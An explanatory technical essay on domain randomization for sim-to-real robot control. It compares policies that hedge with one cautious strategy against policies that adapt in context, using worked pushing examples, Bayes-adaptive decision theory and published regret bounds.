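# Domain randomization: do policies trained on varied simulators hedge or adapt?

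## What domain randomization is and the two behaviours it could produce

Domain randomization is a way of training robot controllers and vision systems in simulation. During training, engineers randomly vary properties of the simulated world, such as friction, mass, motor delay, lighting and colour, usually drawing new settings for each attempt at the task. The reasoning is that a neural network that copes with all of these worlds should also cope with the real one, even though no simulated world matches it exactly.

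A controller that transfers from simulation to a real robot may follow one cautious strategy that works tolerably everywhere, or it may infer the conditions it is in from the first moments of the task and adapt its behaviour to them. Its success rate on the real robot is not enough to tell which it is doing.

### Why one simulator is not enough

Learning by trial and error on a physical robot is slow and hard on the robot. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve the ability to drive around without collisions. Simulators run faster than real time and nothing in them breaks, but every simulator is inaccurate in some way. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) catalogue the errors in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Real materials deform, stick and slip, while simulators use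 simplified contact models. Real motors lag behind their commands. A battery's voltage drops under load, so the joints deliver less torque than the controller was trained with. Other errors are simply wrong parameter values. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, as Muratore, Ramos and colleagues note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), and the resulting commands can be too weak to move the robot.

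Training makes these errors worse, because it favours any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only there. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) describes the clearest early cases. The experimenters evolved neural controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under six centimetres across, in simulators with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the real robot, and with double that amount. One controller from the noiseless simulator circled its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real Khepera never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and hit obstacles on the side where its network was blind. A light-seeking controller from the double-noise simulator moved forward only when random fluctuations raised both of its light readings at the same time. On the real robot, which had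 less noise, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Simulated and real behaviour matched best at the measured noise level, though the experimenters scored the match by eye.

Randomization is meant to keep such tricks from earning high reward. If the size of a turn varies from one attempt to the next, a strategy that needs exact 90-degree turns no longer scores well.

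### The objective

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state and the controller picks an action. The controller then receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state that depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with later rewards counting for less.

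Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return in one simulated world. Domain randomization adds a second average, over worlds. In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, lightly simplified, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{\xi}(s_t,a_t)\right]\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable weights, and $\xi$ is the settings of one simulated world. Physical settings, such as mass, friction, damping and delay, are called dynamics parameters. The distribution $p(\xi)$ determines how often each combination of settings occurs, and in the simplest version of the method the engineers choose it by hand. The trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode of $T$ steps, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r_\xi$ is the reward, and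 $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The inner $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance events within a world, and the outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over worlds.

This formula is an average, so a policy may do badly in a few rare worlds and still score well. In *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026), Fujinami, Lee and colleagues recount that control theorists worked on the same average-case problem before robot learning took it up, alongside methods that guard against the worst case. Some versions of domain randomization optimize for performance in the bad worlds instead of average performance. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, judge that the extra conservatism helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

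The other feature is that the policy does not observe $\xi$. Two worlds in the same state can respond differently to the same action, so the current state is not enough to predict an action's effect, and earlier states and actions carry information about which world the policy is in. A memoryless policy cannot use that information because it receives only the current observation and goal, but a memory policy can, through a recurrent network's internal state or a window of recent history. The formula scores only the return and has no term that rewards or penalizes identifying $\xi$.

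Aljalbout and colleagues define a policy's "performance gap" as the difference between its return in simulation and its return in reality. An overly cautious policy that is equally mediocre in both has no performance gap. The sim-to-real gap, as some theorists define it, is more useful for studying hedging. It is the difference between the best possible return in the real world and the return the simulator-trained policy gets there, so the cautious policy does poorly on it.

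### What varies, and how often

Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, divide the method into visual randomization, which changes how the simulated world looks, and dynamics randomization, which changes how it behaves. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used visual randomization in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They varied the textures of every object, the table and the floor, the number and position of the lights, the placement and field of view of the camera, and the clutter on the table. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used dynamics randomization in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They had a simulated arm push a puck across a table while they varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times its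 default), the damping of each joint and the friction of the puck.

How often a parameter is redrawn affects whether a policy can adapt to it. Peng and colleagues drew masses, damping and friction at the start of each episode and held them fixed to the end, but redrew the sensor noise and the exact delay between actions at every step. A policy with memory can discover that the puck is heavy and use that for the rest of the episode, but it cannot predict the next random error in its sensors from anything it observes. The delays were an intermediate case. Each delay was a fresh draw, but the parameter that governed their typical length stayed fixed for the episode, so a policy could in principle learn that delays tended to be long without being able to predict any single one.

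Researchers usually draw the physics parameters once per episode, for largely practical reasons. Muratore and colleagues point out that this choice has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing the parameters at every step makes training far noisier and typically requires rebuilding the simulation each time. If the cubes in a stack changed size between steps, they would float apart or sink into each other.

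### Where the method came from

The idea predates its name. In 1997, after the Khepera experiments, Jakobi proposed that a simulator could be crude as long as it varied in the right way. He separated the parts of a simulator that model something real from those that only fill gaps. The designer should vary the filler so widely that no controller can rely on it, and the modelled parts just enough to cover the errors in the model. Controllers that still score well in every trial must then ignore the filler and tolerate variation in the modelled parts. Jakobi insisted on variation between trials and not only within them, since controllers can come to depend on noise that is always present, as the light-seeker had. He also warned that no reliable controller evolves if there is too much variation. He did not specify how a controller would achieve the tolerance, leaving that to evolution.

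Deep learning researchers revived the approach for tasks that use camera images. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone to avoid collisions using only rendered hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture, then flew it in real buildings. The next year, Tobin and colleagues named the approach domain randomization. They trained a network to locate objects on a table, hoping that with enough variety in training, the real world would appear to it as "just another variation". Both networks used a single camera image at a time, so neither could learn anything during an episode.

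Randomized physics was developing at the same time. Tobin and colleagues credit earlier work by Mordatch and collaborators, who planned a robot's movements across a set of physical models, and a project that trained a gripper to pivot a tool under random friction and delay. The gripper project's policies had no memory, which Peng and colleagues considered a limitation. They called such policies robust and argued for "adaptive" ones, with a recurrent network that could infer the physics from what had happened so far, without anyone specifying which quantities to estimate. This is implicit system identification. System identification is the engineering term for measuring a machine's physical parameters, and here it would happen inside the network, without the network being trained to output the estimates.

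### Hedging, adaptation and invariance

Suppose someone has to walk down a street that may be icy. They could take short, flat-footed steps the whole way, which is slow on a dry street but safe on an icy one. This is hedging, which means using one strategy that does acceptably across the possible conditions without finding out which one is present.

Another walker starts carefully, notices that her first few steps grip, and lengthens her stride. This is in-context adaptation, in which a policy changes its behaviour during deployment in response to what it has observed, while the network's weights stay fixed. She might also slide one foot forward before putting weight on it, partly to see what happens. This is a test action, taken wholly or partly because its result reveals which world one is in.

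Neither walker cares what colour the paving is. This is invariance, which means ignoring a variation that doesn't affect the right action. Hedging and invariance look alike from outside, since in both cases behaviour stays the same while the world varies. They differ in whether knowing the variation would help. The first walker could speed up if a passer-by told him the street was dry, but he would gain nothing from hearing that the paving was red. Much of visual randomization aims at invariance. Friction and mass usually do change the best action, so a policy that ignores variation in them performs worse than it could.

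*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may act conservatively even on the robot it was designed for. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) makes the same point and adds that even wide ranges are not guaranteed to include the real robot's dynamics. Randomization can also teach a policy to ignore useful cues. If a simulator varies the floor's shine independently of its grip, the policy is likely to learn to ignore shine, even though shine is a good clue to ice on a real street.

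The boundary between hedging and adaptation is less clear than the street example suggests. Fujinami and colleagues give a simple example in which a single number $x_t$ evolves as $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$, where $u_t$ is the controller's push and $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, the magnitude of $x$ grows without limit in both worlds. A memoryless linear controller $u_t=k\,x_t$ could stabilize both only if $a+k$ were between −1 and 1 for both values of $a$, which is impossible for any $k$. The rule $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous value, stabilizes both. It works because $x$ tends to keep its sign in one world and flip it in the other, so comparing the previous value with the current one shows the sign of $a$. The rule is fixed and doesn't estimate $a$, but it pushes in opposite directions in the two worlds for the same current state, so it counts as adaptation by the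 definition above, though about the simplest kind possible.

Surveys tend to classify methods rather than behaviours. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish policies made agnostic to the physics from policies that detect it and react. He and Xu treat randomization and deployment-time adaptation as separate families, but their adaptation family includes a walking controller trained on its own history in randomized simulation. A network with memory, trained on the objective above, may learn to hedge or to adapt, and only testing can show which.

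### What each behaviour predicts

Four kinds of test can help tell whether a policy hedges or adapts. One uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a quantity, such as friction, from a network's internal state. Another compares the policy with an oracle policy, which receives the true dynamics parameters. These parameters are called privileged information because they are available in simulation but hidden from the policy that runs on the robot.

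| Test | Hedging | In-context adaptation | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare behaviour early and late in an episode, in the same situation | No change | Changes as evidence comes in, differently in different worlds | No change |
| Erase the memory partway through | Little effect | Performance drops, then recovers as the policy relearns | Little effect |
| Probe the network for the physical setting | No need for it to be readable | Readable, and more accurately as the episode goes on | No need for it to be readable |
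| Compare return with an oracle policy | A shortfall that lasts all episode | A shortfall mostly in the early steps | No shortfall |

No single row is enough to tell whether a policy hedges or adapts. The words "in the same situation" matter in the first row because simple feedback already makes a robot move differently on ice and on concrete. A controller that pushes until the object arrives will push for longer when friction is high, even though it has learned nothing. Erasing memory can hurt a hedging policy if it was using the memory to smooth noisy sensor readings or estimate speed. A probe may recover the friction value from a network whose actions do not depend on it. A policy may perform almost as well as the oracle only because the parameter hardly matters in that task.

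A single policy can also adapt to some parameters and hedge against others. An arm pushing a puck gets evidence about friction from the first push and can adjust the second, but it can only hedge against sensor errors that change at every step.

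## A worked example: when one cautious action is best and when learning is

In some tasks, hedging earns the highest average return that any policy could earn, even one with perfect memory, so a policy that hedges may have been trained well. In other tasks, a policy that never works out which world it is in misses reward it could have earned. A small invented example, simple enough to solve by hand, shows what makes the difference.

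A robot pushes an object for 10 steps across a surface that is either slippery or rough, with equal chance. The surface stays the same for the whole episode, and the robot cannot see which kind it is. At each step the robot chooses one of three pushes:

| Push | Reward on slippery | Reward on rough | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Firm | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

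After a light or firm push, the robot can tell from the object's motion which surface the object is on. A medium push moves the object the same way on both surfaces, so the robot can't tell which one it is.

### With and without memory

A memoryless policy faces the same choice at every step, because nothing it observes changes. Pushing medium throughout earns 0.6 × 10 = 6. Pushing firm throughout earns 10 on the rough surface and 0 on the slippery one, an average of 5. Pushing light throughout also averages 5, and choosing at random among the three pushes averages between 5 and 6. The best memoryless policy is therefore to hedge by always pushing medium, even though a medium push is not the best choice on either surface. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, use a similar example with two worlds and three actions to prove that this can happen.

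The best memoryless policy depends on how often each surface occurs. If 70% of the simulated surfaces were rough, a firm push would average 0.7, so the best memoryless policy would choose it every time and earn nothing on the slippery surfaces. The firm push becomes the better choice once more than 60% of the surfaces are rough. A method that optimized for the worst case would still choose the medium push, whatever the percentage.

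A memory policy can do much better. It opens with a firm push, which earns 0.5 on average, and then uses the right push for the other nine steps, for an average total of 9.5. It only has to store its last push and whether that push worked, so that it can repeat the push if it did and switch if it didn't. An oracle policy, which is told the surface from the start, earns 10, so the memory policy scores only half a point less on average because it has to identify the surface first.

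In this version of the task, a memory policy that always pushed medium would fall short by 3.5 points. Training could still get stuck on that policy, because until the network learns to use the result of a firm push, each firm push it tries instead of a medium one lowers its average return by 0.1.

The best choice also depends on episode length. In a one-step episode, the robot can't use what it learns, so the medium push is better, earning 0.6 against 0.5 for the firm push. Over $T$ steps, opening with a firm push earns $0.5+(T-1)$, while repeating the medium push earns $0.6\,T$. Learning is therefore better when $T$ exceeds 1.25, so two steps are enough, earning 1.5 against 1.2.

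### When a wrong push ends the episode

Now suppose that a wrong push knocks the object off the table and ends the episode. Opening with a firm push earns 10 on the rough surface and 0 on the slippery one, an average of 5. Medium pushes still earn 6. With $n$ steps left, trying a firm push is worth $0.5\,n$ on average and medium pushes are worth $0.6\,n$, so neither waiting to try it nor lengthening the episode helps. Pushing medium throughout is the best that any policy can do, with or without memory.

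This policy would look like a pure hedger in every test. Its behaviour never changes, erasing its memory has no effect, and it scores 4 points below the oracle policy. These results wouldn't show that training had failed, because a policy that doesn't know the surface can't gain those 4 points. Whether mistakes can be undone also matters in the general theory, where the guarantees in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) require a condition of this kind.

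The answer changes again if medium pushes can reveal the surface. Suppose a wrong push still ends the episode, but each medium push has a one-in-two chance of revealing the surface, perhaps by making the object wobble. The best policy pushes medium until it sees the wobble, then switches to the right push. On average it makes just under two medium pushes ($1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots$). Each earns 0.4 less than the right push would have, so the policy earns about 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. For the first step or two, it behaves the same as the hedging policy.

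### Paying for information

Sometimes a robot can learn only by doing something that earns nothing in itself. Suppose the medium push again reveals nothing and a wrong push still ends the episode, but the robot can also tap the object. The tap is safe, earns 0 and reveals the surface. Tapping once and then using the right push nine times earns 9, while using only medium pushes earns 6.

By tapping first, the robot gives up the 0.6 that a medium push would have earned but gains 0.4 on each remaining step. Tapping is better when $0.4\,(T-1)>0.6$, or when the episode is longer than 2.5 steps. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) proves the general rule for an agent that may run one test before a final decision: the test is worth running exactly when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the loss added by running it.

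The tap's value depends on what else the robot could do. If a medium push has a 0.5 chance of revealing the surface, tapping is a mistake, because it earns 9, compared with about 9.2 without the tap. Tapping is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.4. A memoryless policy should never tap, because it cannot use what the tap reveals. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) restates Howard's 1966 result that information has value only to an agent that can change its action in response.

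An experiment in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) shows what can happen when an agent ignores such tests. Simulated agents had to choose between two goals, only one of which held a reward, and a cue at the end of a dead-end corridor showed which. One agent used Q-MDP, a standard planning shortcut that assumes all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. It visited the cue in about 1% of 200 trials and reached the rewarding goal in about 37%. Another agent, which had to meet a set demand for information, visited the cue every time.

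### Acting on beliefs

So far, each observation has either identified the surface or revealed nothing about it. Real observations usually just shift the odds. Suppose a wrong push still ends the episode and there is no tap, but every medium push gives a noisy clue. After a medium push, the object slides a long way 75% of the time on the slippery surface and 25% of the time on the rough one.

The robot starts with a 50% belief that the surface is slippery. After one long slide, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises the belief to

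$$\frac{0.5\times0.75}{0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.25}=0.75$$

A second long slide raises it to 0.9, while a short slide would bring it back to 0.5.

After one long slide, nine steps remain. A light push now has the better immediate prospects, with an expected reward of 0.75 against 0.6 for a medium push. Committing to light pushes is worth 0.75 × 9 = 6.75. But a medium push would also bring another clue. With probability 0.625 the slide is long, the belief rises to 0.9, and committing is then worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Otherwise the belief returns to 0.5, and the robot can fall back on eight medium pushes, worth 4.8. Altogether, waiting for the second clue is worth at least

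$$0.6+0.625\times7.2+0.375\times4.8=6.9$$

So the robot should push medium again, even though it already thinks that a light push is probably right.

Working backwards from the last step gives the full solution. The robot should push medium until one kind of slide leads the other by two, then commit. When only three steps are left, a lead of one is enough. This policy earns about 8.05 on average. The robot stays cautious while its evidence is weak, but it needs less evidence near the end because little time remains to use more.

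This way of solving the problem has a name, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The trick is to count the agent's belief as part of the state. If $b$ is the belief about which world $\xi$ is present, the best return obtainable in the remaining $n$ steps is

$$V_n(s,b)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_\xi(s,a)+V_{n-1}(s',b')\,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next physical state and $b'$ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken account of what happened. The average runs over the possible worlds, weighted by $b$, and over chance events within them. An action affects future return through $s'$, by moving the object, and through $b'$, by teaching the agent something. A policy that maximizes this quantity is called Bayes-optimal.

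*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works out a case with two slot machines and three pulls. One machine is known to pay 1 half the time, and the other pays 1 with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both have the same expected payout on the first pull, but the best plan starts with the unknown machine and earns 1.667 on average, compared with 1.5 for always using the known one. The formula has no separate reward for curiosity, so the extra 0.167 comes entirely from using the results of early pulls to choose later ones.

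For the same reason, a Bayes-optimal agent explores only to reduce the uncertainty that matters for future return, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. The pushing robot wouldn't give up any reward to learn the colour of the table, because the colour doesn't affect its return.

### Where the idea came from

Long before this idea was used in robot learning, Bellman and Kalaba proposed in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, revised in February 1959, that the state of a decision problem should include the decision-maker's current information as well as the physical situation. Their example is a system that receives random kicks of unknown frequency. The controller's belief about that frequency depends only on how many steps had a kick and how many did not. The pushing robot's belief is simpler because it depends only on which kind of slide has occurred more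 often and by how many.

An action can change both a system and the controller's estimate of it, which the control theorist Feldbaum called the "dual effect". Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, used this idea to split an action's expected cost into three terms. The first ignores uncertainty, the second (caution) rises when the action's outcome is hard to predict, and the third (probing) falls when the action will make later estimates more accurate.

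They tested their method on a two-step task in which the controller didn't know how strongly the system would respond to its input. In the first case, a controller that ignored this uncertainty chose an initial input of 2.53. The best initial input, which they found by simulation, was 1.63, so here the need for caution outweighed the benefit of probing.

In another case, the controller's initial estimate of the response was zero, so four rival methods applied no input at the first step and learned nothing. Their average cost was 24.1. Bar-Shalom and Tse's method applied a substantial input and reduced the cost to 18.7, close to the optimum of 17.6. In the other six cases, a simpler method that didn't plan for learning did slightly better than theirs. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed this to the short task and to "accidental learning" from ordinary control. Episode length and how much ordinary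 actions reveal also matter in the pushing example.

Later researchers extended the approach to general Markov decision processes with unknown dynamics. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) cites work by Martin from 1967 and Duff's 2002 thesis, *Optimal learning*, whose subtitle includes the term "Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes".

### What this means for domain randomization

In Chen and colleagues' formalization, domain randomization is a Bayes-adaptive problem when the policy can use its whole history, and the engineers' randomization distribution is the starting belief. The best policy therefore hedges or adapts depending on which yields more reward in the task, and it may do both, as the robot with noisy clues does.

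A network can behave this way without calculating probabilities explicitly. Garrido-Merchán notes that recurrent networks trained across many tasks can learn to encode an implicit belief in their internal state.

Training may not find the best policy. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, call the exact problem intractable in general. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number of situations an exact planner must consider grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. The survey also describes a common shortcut, which adds to each action's expected reward an estimate of what the agent would gain from learning that action's true value. The shortcut looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue information whose benefits come later.

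Brunskill's *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* shows that an efficient exact solution often exists when there are finitely many possible worlds. The pushing example has two, but the 95 parameters in Peng and colleagues' puck task allow infinitely many. Nobody can compute the best possible return for a task of that size, so there is no exact benchmark for judging whether a trained policy hedges more than it should.

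## What has been proved about policies with and without memory

Chen and colleagues proved several limits on how much the best policy for a randomized simulator could lose in the real world, even when nobody can compute that policy. If the policy has memory and mistakes can be undone, its loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Without memory, the loss per step may never shrink.

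### An ideal learner in a set of worlds

In their model, the simulator contains $M$ worlds that have the same states and actions but respond differently to the actions. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks one world uniformly at random and keeps it until the episode ends, without revealing which it is. This is called a latent Markov decision process because the identity of the world is hidden.

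Chen and colleagues make two large assumptions: that the real world is one of the $M$ worlds, and that training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies that can use the whole history of the episode. Their proofs use only the fact that no other policy has a higher average. They don't work out what this ideal policy does.

The main step is a short lemma. Suppose that some policy, which can be any policy at all, loses at most $C$ in every world compared with the best policy for that world. Then the ideal policy loses at most $M\times C$ in any one world. The proof has three steps:

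1. The first policy loses at most $C$ on average, since it never loses more than that.
2. The ideal policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Its losses in the $M$ worlds therefore add up to at most $M\times C$.
3. None of these losses is negative, because no policy can beat the best policy for a world. So no single loss can exceed the total.

If some policy loses at most 5 points in each of 10 worlds, the ideal policy's losses add up to at most 50. The ideal policy could lose 5 points in every world, or 50 in one world and none in the other nine. Both outcomes score the same under the training objective, but the second is much worse for an engineer whose robot is in the world with the 50-point loss.

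The lemma lets researchers prove guarantees without studying the ideal policy, by designing some other policy that has a small loss in every world.

### How the loss grows with episode length

Chen and colleagues first consider worlds that a policy can tell apart. For any two of these worlds, there is at least one action in one state whose possible results have probabilities that differ by a total of at least $\delta$.

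For this case they design a policy that works by elimination. It takes two candidate worlds, goes to the state where an action's results differ most between them, tries that action many times and discards the candidate that fits the results worse. After at most $M-1$ rounds, one candidate is left, and the policy acts optimally for that world until the episode ends.

The quickest route to the revealing state may depend on which world the policy is in, so the policy tries each world's quickest route in turn, for $2D$ steps each. The diameter $D$ is an upper limit on the average number of steps the best route takes from any state to any other. One of the routes tried is the right one for the policy's world, so each round of attempts reaches the revealing state with probability at least one half.

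The number of tests needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the episode length $H$, and the policy loses almost nothing after them. By the lemma, the ideal policy's loss also grows that slowly.

For worlds that may be too similar to tell apart within an episode, Chen and colleagues design an optimistic policy. It picks the candidate world with the highest achievable long-run reward and acts optimally for that world. If the rewards are as high as expected, the policy loses nothing, even if it is actually in a different world. Otherwise, the results drift away from what would be expected in the candidate world, and the policy eventually discards that candidate and moves on to the next. Its loss grows roughly with the square root of $H$.

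The table gives the results, leaving out constant factors. $S$ is the number of states.

| Conditions | Loss in an episode of $H$ steps |
|---|---|
| Mistakes can be undone, worlds are distinguishable | The ideal policy loses at most $DM^3\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)/\delta^4$ |
| Mistakes can be undone, worlds may be nearly identical | The ideal policy loses at most $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ |
| The same | For any policy, there is a set of worlds in which it loses at least $\sqrt{DMH}$ in one of them |
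| Mistakes may be permanent | The ideal policy can lose an amount proportional to $H$ |

With square-root growth, making an episode 100 times longer multiplies the loss by about 10, so the loss per step falls to about a tenth. The upper and lower limits agree on this growth, apart from a logarithmic factor. But as the number of worlds $M$ increases, the upper limit grows as $M^{1.5}$ and the lower limit only as $M^{0.5}$.

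A row of $M$ slot machines shows why no policy can avoid square-root losses. In each world, a different machine pays slightly more than the rest. The smaller its advantage, the longer the player takes to find that machine. Losses are greatest when the advantage is so small that the search takes about the whole episode, so the player loses a little on most pulls.

The last row of the table comes from an example that is equivalent to choosing among $M$ doors. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the others lead to rooms that give no reward. The agent cannot leave a room after entering it and has no way to tell beforehand which door is right. With 10 doors, any policy loses 90% of the available reward on average. The robot whose wrong push knocks the object off the table has the same problem.

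Chen and colleagues require that every state stay reachable, and call this natural because a mechanical arm can return to any position in a fixed time. The requirement is less natural for a walking robot that can fall or a hand that can drop what it is holding.

They also remark that a policy without memory cannot keep its worst-case loss below an amount proportional to $H$. They don't prove this separately, but it follows from the fact that a memoryless policy uses the same rule every time it returns to a state. If two worlds require different actions there, the policy gives up some reward on each visit in at least one of them, and these losses add up over the episode. For instance, always pushing medium loses 0.4 per step on either surface. But if one memoryless policy is close to the best in every world, memory adds little.

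Together, these results show that an ideal policy must adapt if mistakes can be undone, the worlds require different actions in states that keep recurring, and episodes are long enough. Under the first two conditions, pure hedging loses an amount proportional to $H$, which in long enough episodes is more than the ideal policy can lose. The proofs don't show how the ideal policy adapts, and it need not run deliberate tests as the elimination policy does.

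### When the ideal policy never tests

The ideal policy may also skip a useful test that would sacrifice little reward. Chen and colleagues prove this with a two-action example. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 1 in one special world and less than 0.25 in all the others. There are $4H+5$ worlds for an episode of $H$ steps, or 405 worlds for 100 steps.

Suppose for simplicity that the rewards are fixed, so one try of the risky action reveals whether this is the special world. Trying it loses at least 0.25 in 404 of the 405 worlds. In the special world, the risky action gains 0.5 per step, or 50 over the episode, but that world comes up only once in 405 episodes, so the average gain is about 0.12. The ideal policy therefore never tries the risky action, and it misses out on 50 points if the real world is the special one.

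A policy that tried the risky action once would never lose more than 0.5 in any world. But a policy that does slightly better in common worlds and much worse in a rare one scores higher under the training objective, which is why the lemma has to multiply by $M$. Better training wouldn't help, because that policy is already optimal for the simulated worlds and frequencies that the engineers chose.

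The same problem affects simulators with continuous parameters, which contain infinitely many worlds. For these, Chen and colleagues require the policy's return to change smoothly among worlds close to the real one. The probability of drawing such a world is then in the denominator of their upper bound on the loss, so the guarantee weakens as that probability falls.

The probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world can be very low. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters in their puck task. If a world counted as close only when each independently drawn parameter fell in the half of its range nearest the true value, the probability would be $0.5^{95}$, or about $3\times10^{-29}$. The theorem's limit would then be far larger than any loss that could occur. Leaving parameters that hardly affect the task out of the measure of closeness would raise the probability, but the theorem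 does not explain why policies trained with so many varying parameters work on real robots.

### Uncertainty from too little training

In Chen and colleagues' model, the policy's observations leave out some of the facts that matter. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a similar problem arises even when the observations contain everything the policy needs, if training was too limited for it to learn what they mean.

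Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. After enough practice, the robot reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so the map is the better choice in every one of them and training favours it. But if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo to look through the windows.

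Ghosh and colleagues model this as an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state, and "epistemic" refers to uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Each episode takes place in a world consistent with the training data, chosen with a probability that reflects how plausible it is. If those probabilities are right, the policy that does best in this problem also has the highest expected return in the new situation.

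Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game based on pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the type of garment, lost a point for each wrong answer and kept guessing at the same picture until it was right or had used 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. An agent that switched to random guesses after the first mistake did better, as did one that worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, so the training score did not favor the better strategies.

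A policy needs memory to rule out labels it has already tried. Without memory, the best strategy is to guess at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Suppose a picture has a 90% chance of being a shirt and a 10% chance of being a coat. The best memoryless policy guesses "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25% of the time, and makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average. Always guessing "shirt" averages 2 wrong guesses when the limit is 20 guesses, while a policy that remembers its first guess averages 0.1.

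Random guessing is a form of hedging, even though the agent doesn't settle on one cautious action. It can look like learning, because the agent may fail with one guess and then succeed with another. But unlike an agent that learns, an agent that guesses randomly never becomes less likely to repeat a wrong guess.

The randomness also has to be in the right place. Ghosh and colleagues describe a maze of branching paths whose goal is at either the far left or the far right. Without memory, the best policy picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps going the same way. With 10 forks, it reaches the goal in half its attempts, while a policy that chooses at random at every fork succeeds in 1 of 1,024. Some training methods add the same amount of randomness everywhere to encourage exploration, but this can't replace knowing where the uncertainty is.

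Ghosh and colleagues proved that the best memoryless policy can consist entirely of actions that are suboptimal in every possible world, like the medium push. The proof doesn't cover policies with memory, which in their example could try a risky action once and then repeat or avoid it depending on the result. But the best policy with memory can still include actions that are suboptimal in every world. For example, a robot that doesn't know the surface may do best to tap the object first, even though tapping is never the best action for a robot that already knows it.

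To reduce the problem in practice, they trained four policies for each of four video games. Each policy learned from an overlapping sample of the game's 200 training levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with the combined policy. On new levels, the combined policy beat standard training in three games and matched it in the fourth. The policies chose their actions from the current image alone, so the improvement came from better hedging.

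### One feedback rule for the average world

In linear quadratic control, researchers often build hedging into the problem. The state $x$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+B\,u_t+w_t$$

where $u_t$ is the control input, $w_t$ is random noise, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the system. The cost is a long-run average of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. If the system is known, the best controller is a fixed rule, $u_t=K\,x_t$. Domain randomization looks for the single $K$ with the lowest average cost over many possible systems. The controller responds to the state, but it uses the same rule in every world and cannot learn which one it is in.

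*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example of how serious the consequences can be. The true system has $A=1.05$ and $B=1$, and the objective heavily penalizes control effort. A controller designed for a slightly wrong estimate, $A=1.01$, pushes back too weakly, and the state grows without limit.

Suppose the designer knows only that $A$ is between 0.3 and 1.8. A fixed rule $u=k\,x$ stabilizes every system in that range only if $k$ is between −1.3 and −0.8. On the true system, every such rule has a cost of at least about 680, compared with 112 for the best rule, so hedging makes the cost at least six times as high. A controller with memory could estimate $A$ from the first steps and then use a much gentler rule. Its early mistakes would not affect the cost, which is a long-run average.

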